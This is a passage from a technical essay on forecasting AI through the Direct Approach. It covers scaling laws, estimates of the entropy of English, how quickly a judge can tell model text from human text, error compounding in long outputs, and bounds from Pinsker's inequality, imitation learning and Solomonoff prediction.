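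Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* starts from the same scaling law and gives a median arrival year of 2029. Much of the difference comes from Liu holding GPT-4's algorithms and price per operation fixed. Forethought cites estimates that training computation has been rising fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the amount needed about threefold a year. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 12 a year, so a factor of 90 takes less than two years and a factor of two billion takes about nine. Spending can't grow that fast for long, and Epoch's model caps it, but we can still infer little about dates from the 200-year bill.

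### How slow are human judges?

Liu also tried to measure the slowdown, using a 2023 online game called "Human or Not?". Players chatted for two minutes, in messages of at most 100 characters, and then guessed whether they had been talking to a person or a bot. They were right 60 to 70% of the time, which Liu converted into odds of 6:4 to 7:3. Liu estimated that each side wrote 30 to 50 tokens, so players gained 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. An ideal judge of GPT-4 would gain 0.14 nats per token, so the slowdown is a factor of 5 to 14.

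This estimate is weak. The bots ran on several companies' models, but Liu compared their pooled results with a loss for GPT-4 alone, which he inferred from a guess at its training computation. That loss measures prediction of web text, whereas the game was a chat in which players could ask anything. His token count is also a rough estimate.

The slowdown idea also doesn't fit the game's results. Somebody who divides every piece of evidence by 10 ends a two-minute chat with odds closer to even than an ideal judge's, but leaning the same way, so both make the same guess. At 0.14 nats per token, an ideal judge would be right more than nine times in ten after 30 to 50 tokens. The players did much worse, so if 0.14 is anywhere near right, they were missing evidence or misreading it. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, raised a similar doubt because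 a judge who knew his own slowdown could correct for it. He suggested that people also have an error rate, taking some evidence to point the wrong way.

The forecast depends heavily on the slowdown, and worse judges make the predicted date earlier. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested a version of the interactive model with a median of 2033, whose 10th and 90th percentiles for the slowdown were 6.6 and 433. Changing these to 5 and 100 moved the median to 2039, and changing them to 2 and 5 moved it to 2076. Liu's estimate would fall between those two. Requiring ten times as much text moved the median to 2057.

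Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to compare when human judges and an ideal judge reach a decision. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it. They would earn rewards for speed and for being right about as often as they claimed. Liu points out that the ideal judge needs to know how likely a human is to write phrases that may never have occurred in any corpus. He suggests having volunteers tell two language models apart instead, since both models' probabilities are known exactly. That would measure how people handle evidence, though perhaps not the kind of evidence that separates a machine from a person.

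### Is the fitted constant the entropy of English?

The rule needs an excess loss, and the Direct Approach obtains one by treating $E$ as the entropy of human text. One objection is that $E$ is only the value at which the loss curve levels off for one family of networks, trained in one way on one dataset. A different architecture might level off lower, and scientific papers surely have a different entropy from web pages. Barnett and Besiroglu accept that the fitted law applies only to the models and data used to fit it.

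A network can't use anything outside its context window, and the long-range dependencies that Scheibner and colleagues measured may reach beyond it. Even a flexible family of networks with unlimited size and data might therefore not approach the true entropy. If $E$ exceeds the true entropy by even 0.05 nats per token, an ideal judge needs only 46 tokens to catch the largest model anyone could train. A judge that needs ten times as much text would catch it in 460 tokens, which is still much shorter than a research paper.

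Independent estimates of the entropy are too rough to check this. Liu collected those made since Shannon's:

| Method | Year | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing game, longer contexts and more books than Shannon's | 1955 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Betting game | 1978 | at most 1.3 |
| Model of word triples | 1992 | at most 1.75 |
| Combined models of short sequences | 2002 | at most 1.46 |
| Compression, extrapolated to an unlimited codebook | 2002 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
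| Best compression of a Wikipedia file, any program | 2023 | at most 0.86 |
| Chinchilla's irreducible loss, 1.69 nats per token | 2022 | about 0.54 |

Most of these are upper bounds, so the low Chinchilla figure doesn't contradict them. The Chinchilla figure also depends on Liu's conversion of 4.5 characters per token, and he warns that much depends on how well a tokenizer fits the text. Lower bounds are much harder to get. Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 is valid only if the player guesses ideally. For example, a text that strictly alternates between two letters has zero entropy, but a player who always guesses the wrong letter first would produce a "lower bound" well above zero.

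GPT-4's supposed excess loss of 0.14 nats per token is only 0.045 bits per character, far smaller than the disagreements in the table. Newer measurements with language models are more precise but still not precise enough. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) puts their noise at about 0.02 bits per character when the context is long, nearly half of that excess loss. In its theory, the loss falls slowly with context because the text's effective grammar remains uncertain, so a predictor would still be learning about the text deep into it.

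In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) revised DeepMind's estimate of the irreducible loss, the Chinchilla constant, from 1.69 to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. They refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from the colours of the dots in a published chart. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. The difference of 0.12 nats is almost as large as the whole excess loss that Liu assigned to GPT-4.

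With the new values, GPT-4's excess loss falls to about 0.084 nats, an ideal judge needs 28 tokens instead of 16, and halving the excess loss takes 49 times the computation instead of 90. Getting the 4,000-word paper past the judge then takes about nine million times GPT-4's computation, which at Liu's prices would cost one year of world output instead of 200. When Convergence Analysis put the new fit into Epoch's original notebook, whose assumptions differ somewhat from the interactive model's, the median year moved from 2054 to 2044 and the median requirement fell from $10^{36}$ to $10^{34}$ FLOP.

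A better fit doesn't remove the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four real sets of scaling data, including the reconstructed Chinchilla points, for curves that fit at least as well as the one the standard method returns. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest training run in each set, the estimates of the computation needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this comes from the standard method's failure to find the best fit, but on artificial data the estimates from two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. DeepMind's runs used less than $10^{23}$ FLOP, so a forecast at $10^{34}$ extends the curve by a factor of at least a hundred billion.

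DeepMind's more popular second method estimates only the exponents, so it cannot supply the constant. The method also has other faults, which *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) traces to fitting parabolas to the data.

### Mixed sources, and judges who ask questions

Because tokens depend on one another, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that text is stationary (its statistics are the same wherever one starts reading) and ergodic (a long enough sample shows everything the source does). A theorem then guarantees that the average step converges to the excess loss in the long run. Barnett and Besiroglu admit that natural language satisfies neither assumption. A mixture of authors, for example, is not ergodic, because a text by Ann never turns into one by Ben. Evidence may accumulate faster in imitations of Ann than in imitations of Ben. Liu would split the source into ergodic parts and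 treat each separately, which gives a different length for each author rather than a single figure for the model. Sempere wondered whether texts with new scientific discoveries could fit the assumption.

Sixteen tokens are also too few to count as the long run. The chain rule, which doesn't need stationary text, still gives the judge's expected total after any number of human-written tokens. But the average loss over long documents may differ from the loss on their opening lines, which are all that a judge with 16 tokens has read.

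Liu's judge also reads without asking questions, whereas Turing's interrogator can steer towards unusual prompts that barely affect the loss. Excess loss doesn't limit how quickly such an interrogator can tell the model from a human. Even for a judge who only reads, a loss measured on human-written prefixes leaves out any errors that build up in the model's own text.

Sempere also raised the case of a nearly perfect model that occasionally produces a clear tell, like the misshapen hands in machine-made pictures. Suppose a model matches human text except that each token has a 1% chance of being a symbol nobody ever writes. Its excess loss is −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 nats, so the rule gives 230 tokens. That is correct when the judge is reading human text and gains confidence slowly. When the judge is reading the model's text, the test takes 100 tokens on average, because it ends at the first odd symbol.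 Here $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is infinite, although the excess loss is tiny.

### One wrong token in a thousand

A mistake can also be serious without being strange. Suppose a program of 1,000 tokens works only if one comparison is "less than" rather than "less than or equal to". Human programmers get it right 99% of the time, while the model gets it right half the time but otherwise writes exactly as they do. The divergence at that token is 0.64 nats. Half of the model's programs fail, but averaged over all 1,000 tokens, the divergence adds only 0.0006 nats per token to the loss, under half a percent of the 0.14 in Liu's calculation. Predicting the wording of comments slightly better could lower the loss by more than that without fixing any of the failing programs.

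Arguments have the same weakness. If a proof has ten essential steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, only 35% of its proofs are sound, even if the prose connecting the steps is flawless.

An ideal judge would catch this at the first broken program, which turns up after two programs on average and gives odds of 50 to 1 in favour of the machine. A person who reads the code without running it might pass dozens of broken programs, while someone with a test suite would do about as well as the ideal judge. The slowdown therefore depends on the type of error and on the judge's tools, and a single constant can't describe both how well a reader notices style and how easily they miss a wrong comparison in code. Barnett and Besiroglu do allow their judge tools and unlimited time, and they meant their experiment to test whether the slowdown is constant. But for work like programming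 and proof, checking the answers would be more informative than converting a loss into a number of tokens.

### A 2023 upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu called their estimate highly speculative and described the distribution as a soft upper bound, since competent AI may take less compute than imitating people to this standard. Epoch AI later adjusted for this by reducing the gap between the requirement and $10^{25}$ FLOP to five sevenths of its size in orders of magnitude, so a requirement of $10^{34}$ FLOP becomes about $3\times10^{31}$. With that adjustment, the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2029 and 90% by 2084. The model's last listed update is from March 2024.

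Those dates are so spread out that the years since haven't tested them. Turing tests since 2025 don't test the formula directly either, because they use post-trained chatbots and judges who ask questions. Epoch's later forecasting model, GATE, used a different method. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), GATE followed a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which started from the computation it would take to train a human brain.

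Developers have also put much of their effort into post-training that rewards correct answers, which can make a model more competent without making it better at predicting human text. The Direct Approach gives an upper bound, so it would not be refuted if transformative AI arrived early. A model with an excess loss of around 0.005 nats per token that still could not do a scientist's work would count against it, but current estimates of the entropy of English are far too rough to identify such a model.

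## Do small prediction errors build up in long outputs?

A language model learns from prefixes people wrote, but it generates text from prefixes it wrote itself, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. One mistake could lead the model into text unlike its training data, where it makes mistakes more often, until the output becomes incoherent.

Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, turned a simple version of this worry into a formula in 2023. His thread survives on a page of notes in Japanese, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*. Let $e$ be the probability that a generated token leaves the tree of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

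$$(1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is almost never correct. LeCun granted that training can make $e$ smaller, but halving it only doubles how long an answer can be with the same chance of being correct. He concluded that a real solution would require models that don't generate text token by token.

### Are the errors independent, and can a model repair them?

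Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points to two assumptions behind it: that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from them. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

LeCun's formula holds under a slightly weaker assumption than independence. By the chain rule, the probability that all $n$ tokens are correct is the product of the terms $1-e_t$, where $e_t$ is the chance of an error at token $t$ when every earlier token is correct. The formula follows if $e_t$ is constant. If $e_t$ falls fast enough, the product does not approach zero as $n$ grows. With $e_t = 1/(t+1)^2$, for example, the probability that the whole output is correct stays above one half at any length.

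*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that real text is closer to this case because most of the risk lies in a few key tokens, whose number grows more slowly than the text, while the others get easier to predict as context builds up. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token output each have a 1% risk of error and the rest have none, about 82% of outputs are correct. This pattern is plausible for prose, but less so for a long calculation in which every digit matters.

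The error rate can also rise as the output gets longer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on repetitive tasks with a single right answer at each step. Accuracy over the whole sequence was nearly perfect for short sequences, then dropped to zero around a certain length, faster than LeCun's formula predicts. The study's explanation is that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. Earlier mistakes can't be the cause, because a sequence stops being perfect at its first mistake, so something else about long outputs must make that first mistake more likely.

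Earlier mistakes do matter for what happens afterwards. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough model in which the failure rate at step $t$ is a base rate $\bar q$ plus a constant $c$ times the sum of all earlier failure rates. The solution is

$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With a base rate of 0.1% and $c = 0.05$, the failure rate is about 1% at step 50 and 12.5% at step 100. Nobody fitted these values to data, and the model assumes that the harm from a mistake is permanent.

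Suppose that a model goes wrong with probability $e$ at each token and, once wrong, gets back on track with probability $r$ at each token. In the long run it is on track for a fraction $r/(e+r)$ of the time. With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, that is about 91%, however long the text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) similarly counts drift only from the point where the text's meaning can no longer return to the target. A clumsy synonym therefore doesn't count as drift, but a false premise may, because it can spoil everything after it.

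The evidence on repair is mixed. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that the mismatch between training and generation made models somewhat worse, but that the gap did not widen as the prefix got longer. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that, without outside feedback, weaker models such as GPT-3.5 corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. One hypothesis is that the errors a strong model still makes are deeper and harder to fix. If so, better training lowers both $e$ and $r$.

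LeCun's formula also gives the probability that an answer is correct, but a good imitator of human text makes the same kinds of mistakes as people, and as often. How human-like the text is therefore depends on how much the model's errors differ from human ones, which the excess loss measures.

### Pinsker's inequality

Pinsker's inequality turns excess loss into a limit on what a judge can do. If $D$ is the KL divergence between whole human documents and whole model documents, in nats, then every judge's advantage is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. Since the divergence adds up over tokens, a document of $n$ tokens with excess loss $\Delta$ per token gives

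$$\text{advantage} \le \sqrt{\frac{n\Delta}{2}}$$

The proof is short. Suppose a judge says "machine" on a fraction $a$ of human documents and a fraction $b$ of the model's. Reducing each document to a one-word verdict can only lose information, so $D$ is at least the divergence between two coins with probabilities $a$ and $b$:

$$D \;\ge\; a\ln\frac ab + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b} \;\ge\; 2(a-b)^2$$

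For the last step, we subtract the right side from the middle and differentiate with respect to $b$, which gives $(b-a)\left(\frac{1}{b(1-b)}-4\right)$. The second factor is never negative because $b(1-b)$ is at most 1/4, so the difference is smallest at $b=a$, where it is zero.

Pinsker's bound can be close to the advantage a judge actually achieves. In the tea-drinker example, a judge who says "machine" whenever "coffee" appears is right about half of the model's sentences and wrong about a quarter of the human ones, an advantage of 0.25. The divergence is 0.131 nats, so the bound on the advantage is 0.256.

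At an excess loss of 0.0001 nats per token, the limit is 0.1 for a document of 200 tokens and 0.32 for 2,000. At 20,000 tokens it is 1, which is uninformative because no advantage can exceed 1. At the 0.14 nats per token that Liu estimated for GPT-4, the limit reaches 1 after about 14 tokens. The inequality therefore can't show that long outputs from a model with that much excess loss are hard to tell from human text.

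However, the inequality does answer the basic worry about exposure bias. The loss averages over prefixes that people wrote, but the inequality limits what a judge can detect in documents that the model wrote from the first token to the last. A model that often produces strange tokens will have a higher loss, because any probability it gives to them is taken away from the tokens that people write.

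LeCun's case shows the cost exactly. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of being a fatal error that no human would make, and the model otherwise matches human text. Its excess loss is $\Delta = -\ln(1-e)$, so

$$(1-e)^n = \exp(-n\Delta)$$

At an error rate $e$ of 0.0001 nats per token, 2% of 200-token documents and 86% of 20,000-token documents contain a fatal error. LeCun is right that any fixed error rate of this kind eventually ruins the output, but this happens at a length of about $1/e$ tokens. Whether it matters therefore depends on how small $e$ is and how much we want the model to write.

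A judge can also grow more confident without the text getting worse. If a model uses "whilst" slightly too often, a judge will notice after enough pages, even though page 40 is as good as page 1.

### What imitation learning adds

Engineers met the same problem when they trained machines to copy people's actions. A self-driving car trained on recordings of good drivers gets few examples of how to return from the edge of the road. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) traces the standard analysis to Ross and Bagnell in 2010. Suppose the imitator errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in situations the expert would reach, and does everything wrong after its first error. Over $H$ steps, it has $H$ chances to make that error, which can spoil up to $H$ steps, so the expected number of wrong steps grows like $\epsilon H^2$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps,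 the imitator gets about 5 steps wrong on average, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only its own step. Ross and Bagnell showed that errors can grow this fast even in a system with only three states.

The usual remedy, like the one Ortega and colleagues proposed for self-delusion, is to have an expert show the imitator what to do after its own mistakes. The damage then grows only in proportion to $H$, provided that the imitator can recover from a single bad action.

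Foster and colleagues showed that log loss can often do as well without the expert. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the expert and the imitator follow the same path until they first disagree. So the chance that the imitator ever departs from the expert on its own path equals the chance that it would disagree somewhere on the expert's path, and the training data show the expert's path. The older analysis bounded the error rate per step and multiplied it by the number of steps. Foster and colleagues instead treated each whole sequence as one example and bounded the chance of any departure directly.

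The bound uses the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are:

$$D_H^2(p,q) = \sum_x \left(\sqrt{p(x)} - \sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2$$

No judge's advantage can exceed $D_H$. Suppose training picks the model with the lowest log loss on $m$ documents from a finite set of candidates $\Pi$, and that the true distribution is in the set. Then with 95% probability,

$$D_H^2(p,q) \le \frac{2\ln(20\,|\Pi|)}{m}$$

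The error bound doesn't depend on the length of the documents. This is compatible with Pinsker's inequality because longer training documents contain more tokens, so the error per token can shrink as the documents grow.

The result requires the candidates to use the same parameters at every position, as transformers do, because otherwise the set $\Pi$ grows with the length. The possible loss doesn't depend on length if we give an essay one overall mark between 0 and 1, but it grows with length if we give each sentence its own points. For experts who act partly at random, as human writers do, the number of documents needed to keep that loss constant grows with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this in general. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, length made no difference or helped slightly. The results for small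 language models were similar, but less clear.

The bound is also very weak for a realistic network. A billion 16-bit parameters allow $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ candidates, so guaranteeing an advantage of at most 0.1 would take about two trillion documents. Real training may need far fewer documents, but this theorem doesn't show that.

### When no available model fits

The condition that the true distribution is among the candidates almost certainly fails for human text. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found cases without this condition in which some candidate has a squared Hellinger distance of at most $\epsilon^2$ from the true distribution, but minimising log loss picks a different candidate. For sequences of $H$ tokens, the squared distance of the chosen candidate is at least of order $\epsilon^2 H$, until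 this lower bound levels off at a constant.

Suppose model A writes 99% of documents exactly as people do, but has an excess loss of 1 nat per token on human documents of the remaining 1%. Model B is slightly wrong everywhere, with an excess loss of 0.005 nats per token. A's average excess loss is 0.01 nats per token, so B has the lower log loss. Yet no judge can have an advantage of more than 0.01 against A, while an ideal judge needs only about 460 tokens of B's text to reach odds of 10 to 1, by the rule of the sequential test.

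Rohatgi and colleagues asked whether a different training method could avoid this buildup of error. A known statistical estimator can in principle, because it keeps the error within a constant factor of the best candidate model's at any length, but it is too hard to compute in practice. With any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token, the error can in the worst case exceed the best candidate's by a factor proportional to length. For a simplified class of models with fixed features, they proved under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can do much better in general. When there are only two possible tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide that factor by any chosen constant, though larger constants require more computation.

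These are worst cases, and being slightly wrong about human text doesn't always lead to them. Log loss avoids the problem if some candidate is close to the truth by a stricter measure that heavily penalises giving too little probability to things people write. Model A fails that test because of its terrible 1%. Nobody knows which case real networks are closer to.

### Drift in generated text

Early measurements suggested that drift does occur. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared a model's uncertainty on human text with its uncertainty while generating. They measured both as perplexity, the exponential of the loss or entropy per word, which is roughly the number of plausible next words. For an accurate model, the two should be nearly equal.

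| Model and training text | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity of its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network, GBW corpus | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer, GBW corpus | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2, WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

The entropy of all four models' predictions rose as they generated more text. This doesn't contradict the 2019 finding that exposure bias did limited damage, since that study measured quality, diversity and consistency, while Braverman and colleagues measured entropy.

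These models are old, but making models larger doesn't seem to be enough to stop the drift. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that the mismatch shrinks very slowly as models grow. They suggest this is why people cut off unlikely tokens about as aggressively when sampling from large models as from small ones. This truncation keeps the text from drifting but distorts the learned distribution.

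Braverman and colleagues also found a way to correct the drift while lowering the model's loss on human text. They reweighted the model's documents by how surprising they were, and chose the strength of the reweighting that gave the lowest loss. This choice also makes the two uncertainties match. The exact method requires a sum over all possible documents, but an approximation that looks one word ahead cut the perplexity of one recurrent network's output by about 20 points. The same idea works for any measurable difference between a model's text and human text, since correcting the difference lowers the loss.

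### From a successful judge to a lower loss

Cao and Vempala built a general theorem on this idea. Their judge examines the next $k$ tokens after a prefix that is always human-written, and its advantage is averaged over all positions in the document. Pinsker's inequality limits this advantage to $\sqrt{k\Delta/2}$, which depends on the length of the window rather than the document. If $\Delta$ is 0.0001 nats per token, a judge with a 200-token window has an advantage of at most 0.1, even in a document of 20,000 tokens.

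That bound still requires knowing the excess loss, which nobody can measure. The theorem gets around this. Suppose a judge $d$ returns 1 more often on the model's text than on human text, with advantage $\alpha$. We can then improve the model by making the continuations that the judge flags less likely:

$$q'(\text{block} \mid \text{prefix}) \propto q(\text{block} \mid \text{prefix})\, e^{-\alpha d}$$

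Cao and Vempala prove that this lowers the log loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$ per token. In the tea-drinker example, the judge flags "coffee" with an advantage of 0.25. Multiplying the model's 0.5 for "coffee" by $e^{-0.25}$ and rescaling gives 0.438 for "coffee" and 0.562 for "tea". The loss falls by 0.055 nats, from 0.693 to 0.638, which is more than the guaranteed 0.016.

For longer windows, the blocks overlap, so the correction can't apply to all of them at once. Cao and Vempala sort the blocks into $k$ groups by starting position, so that blocks within a group don't overlap, and correct the group in which the judge does best. The corrected model still produces one token at a time. To find the probability that a given token comes next, it goes through every possible block of $k$ tokens, weights each one according to the judge's output, and adds up the weights of the blocks that begin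 with that token.

They then show how to build the corrected model as a recurrent network, which processes text in order and carries a working memory forward. The new network contains the old one, the judge and a second copy of the working memory for trying out continuations. Each correction adds a modest number of nodes because it copies only the memory, not the whole network.

Suppose we train a network to the lowest loss possible for its size, then do the same with a slightly larger one. If some judge of limited size had an advantage above $\epsilon$ against the smaller network, the larger network would be large enough to include the correction, and its loss would be lower by more than $\epsilon^2/4k$. So if the loss falls by less than that, we can conclude that no such judge exists, without having to search for one or know what it would test.

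A network that gives every token equal probability has a loss of $\ln|\Sigma|$, where $|\Sigma|$ is the number of distinct tokens, and the loss can't go below zero, so there can be at most $4k\ln|\Sigma|/\epsilon^2$ such large drops. For ten-token windows, a margin of 0.1 and a vocabulary of two tokens, that is about 2,800. Cao and Vempala pick the starting size at random from a range ten times as long, so the first pair of sizes is enough at least 90% of the time.

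For a fixed vocabulary and judges of size up to $\ell$, the final network has size

$$O\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\epsilon^4}(\ell+k)\right)$$

This doesn't depend on the length of the document. Halving the margin multiplies the bound by 16.

The bound on running time is much worse. If a judge takes $\tau$ steps and there are two possible tokens, the network takes at most $\tau\,(k2^k)^{O(k/\epsilon^2)}$ steps per token. For windows of ten tokens and a margin of 0.1, the second factor is around $10^{4000}$ even if the hidden constant is 1. Some of this running time may be unavoidable, because a small judge can check answers that are very hard to find, such as a list of prime factors. In other cases, a model might be able to add up the continuations without listing them all.

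The theorem also covers only recurrent networks, whereas most current language models are transformers. It assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss for each network size, but doesn't address whether gradient descent does so. The loss in the theorem is an average over the whole distribution, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many documents are needed to estimate it well enough.

### When the model writes the whole document

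The theorem's guarantee holds at any point in a document of any length, so Cao and Vempala present it as an answer to accumulating errors. But the judge's prefix in the theorem always comes from human text. After the first window, a model writing a novel from an opening line has only its own words to continue from, and the guarantee doesn't cover those prefixes.

Cryptographers often extend this kind of guarantee to longer texts by replacing the human text with model text one window at a time. If each replacement were hard to detect, the judge's advantage on the whole document would be at most the sum of its advantages on the individual replacements. But to test one replacement, the judge would have to run the model to write the rest of the document. It would therefore have to contain the model, and the theorem covers only judges much smaller than the model. Even if this worked, ten windows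 with a margin of 0.1 each would give a bound of 1, which is uninformative because no judge's advantage can exceed 1.

Suppose a model writing a story has a 5% chance in every 200 tokens of changing a character's name for no reason, which no human author would do. A judge who sees one 200-token window at a time has an advantage of about 0.05 in telling the model's text from a human's, well within a margin of 0.1. But a story of 20,000 tokens has 100 windows, and if the chance stays the same throughout, only $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, of the stories keep every name consistent. This is LeCun's formula with windows in place of tokens. To rule out this buildup, we need a low excess loss over the whole document or evidence that the model corrects such errors.

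## What does the argument from Kolmogorov complexity prove?

Cao and Vempala's theorem assumes that training finds the best network of each size. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a prediction method that needs no such training, but no computer can carry it out. The method starts with no knowledge of the language, and its total excess loss is finite even on an endless text, as long as some computer program with a supply of random numbers could have produced that text.

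### The shortest program for a string

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops. The program must be written in a fixed language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so that a computer can detect where each program ends.

*'Ideal learning' of natural language* (Chater and Vitányi, 2007) gives the example of a sequence that repeats "10" a million times. A program of only a few hundred bits can print all two million symbols. A sequence of two million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-20}$ programs shorter than $n-20$ bits. Fewer than one string in a million therefore has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself.

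The choice of language matters only up to a constant. A program written in one language will run in another if we add an interpreter, so the two complexities of a string differ by at most the length of an interpreter, whatever the string. We can also define the complexity $K(\mu)$ of a distribution $\mu$, as the length of the shortest program that turns coin flips into text with that distribution. (The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem is a separate result, about building functions rather than about program length.)

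No program can compute $K(x)$ for every string. Suppose a 100,000-bit program could. With a few more lines of code, it could search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is above a million bits. This slightly longer program would then print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. If the original program were longer, the same argument would work with a threshold higher than a million bits.

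We can find upper bounds on $K(x)$ by running all programs side by side and noting the shortest one that has printed $x$ so far. But a shorter program may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever finish.

### Turning a predictor into a compressor

Arithmetic coding, a method of compressing text with a predictor, connects programs and predictions. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It then takes the piece belonging to the actual first token, divides it in the same way among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the document. By the chain rule, the width of the last piece is the probability $q(x)$ of the whole document. Any point inside that piece identifies the document, and some point there can be written in binary with at most two digits more than $\log_2 \frac{1}{q(x)}$.

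In the four-document example, "tea" gets the piece from 0 to 0.4 and "coffee" gets the rest. "Coffee thanks" gets the piece from 0.6 to 1. Its code can be 11, because every binary fraction that begins 0.11 lies between 0.75 and 1. "Tea thanks" is a quarter as common and gets the piece from 0.3 to 0.4, so it needs a longer code, such as 0101. Somebody with the same predictor can repeat the divisions and recover the document from its code.

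The length of the compressed file is therefore the model's total log loss in bits, give or take two bits. Somebody who lacks the predictor needs a description of it as well, so for any predictor $q$ that a computer can run,

$$K(x) \le K(q) + \log_2\frac{1}{q(x)} + \text{a small constant}$$

We can also turn a code into a predictor. If the code gives document $x$ a codeword of $\ell(x)$ bits, and no codeword is the beginning of another, then the numbers $2^{-\ell(x)}$ add up to at most 1 and can serve as probabilities. The log loss on $x$ is then $\ell(x)$ bits, so better compression means lower log loss. This suggests building a predictor from the shortest possible codes.

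### Solomonoff's predictor

Chater and Vitányi explain Solomonoff's construction with a variant of the monkey at a typewriter. A monkey that types binary digits at random produces any particular string of a billion digits with probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, whether the string encodes Shakespeare or noise. If we connect the keyboard to a computer that runs whatever the monkey types, strings with short programs become far more likely than strings without them. The Solomonoff predictor $M$ gives each string $x$ the probability that the computer's output begins with $x$:

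$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $p$ runs over the programs whose output begins with $x$ (leaving out any that only add digits to a program already counted), and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$. The probability that $y$ comes next is $M(xy)/M(x)$. Programs whose output doesn't match the text so far are excluded, and the shortest of the remaining programs carry the most weight. There is no separate training stage, because the whole corpus is treated as a very long prefix.

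Now suppose that the text comes from a source $\mu$ that a program can simulate. The monkey might begin by typing the shortest program for $\mu$, which happens with probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$. From then on, the computer behaves like $\mu$ and prints $x$ with probability $\mu(x)$. That is only one of many ways to get $x$, so

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

Taking logarithms gives $\log_2 \frac{\mu(x)}{M(x)} \le K(\mu)$ for every string. The average of the left side over text from $\mu$ is the KL divergence, which the chain rule splits into one term per token:

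$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<i}\sim\mu}\Big[D\big(\mu(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\,\|\,M(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\big)\Big] \le K(\mu)$$

The right side doesn't depend on $n$, so the total excess loss is at most $K(\mu)$ bits however long the text is, and the average per token is at most $K(\mu)/n$. (The probabilities that $M$ gives to the next token add up to less than 1, because some programs never print anything more. Rescaling them to add up to 1 can only lower the loss.) Solomonoff proved a version of this bound in 1978, in which the expected total squared error in the probability of the next bit is at most about $0.35\,K(\mu)$.

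The proof doesn't require documents to be independent or the statistics of text to stay the same over time, assumptions that other arguments about prediction often need. The same inequality also holds on any individual text, whatever its source, with any computable predictor in place of $\mu$. For example, a language model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters takes about $1.1\times10^{12}$ bits to describe, so over a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the loss of $M$ could exceed that model's loss by at most 0.075 bits per token, and it could be much lower.

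### How large is the constant?

A finite total is reassuring only if it is small compared with the amount of text. Nobody knows $K(\mu)$ for human writing. The program would have to contain grammar, vocabulary, and enough information about the world and people to give every continuation the right probability. The values in the table are illustrations, not estimates, and assume a corpus of $1.5\times10^{13}$ tokens.

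| Assumed $K(\mu)$ | Size as a file | Limit on average excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10^9$ bits | 125 megabytes | 0.00007 bits per token |
| $1.2\times10^{11}$ bits | 15 gigabytes | 0.008 bits per token |
| $10^{14}$ bits | 12.5 terabytes | 6.7 bits per token |

With $10^9$ bits, Pinsker's inequality limits a judge who reads 200 tokens from a random point in the corpus to an average advantage of 0.07. For a document of 20,000 tokens, the limit is 0.68. This holds even when $M$ generates the whole document, provided that it has the earlier part of the corpus as its prefix. The middle row corresponds to an excess loss of 0.0056 nats per token, the value required for scientific papers at the midpoints of Epoch's guesses.

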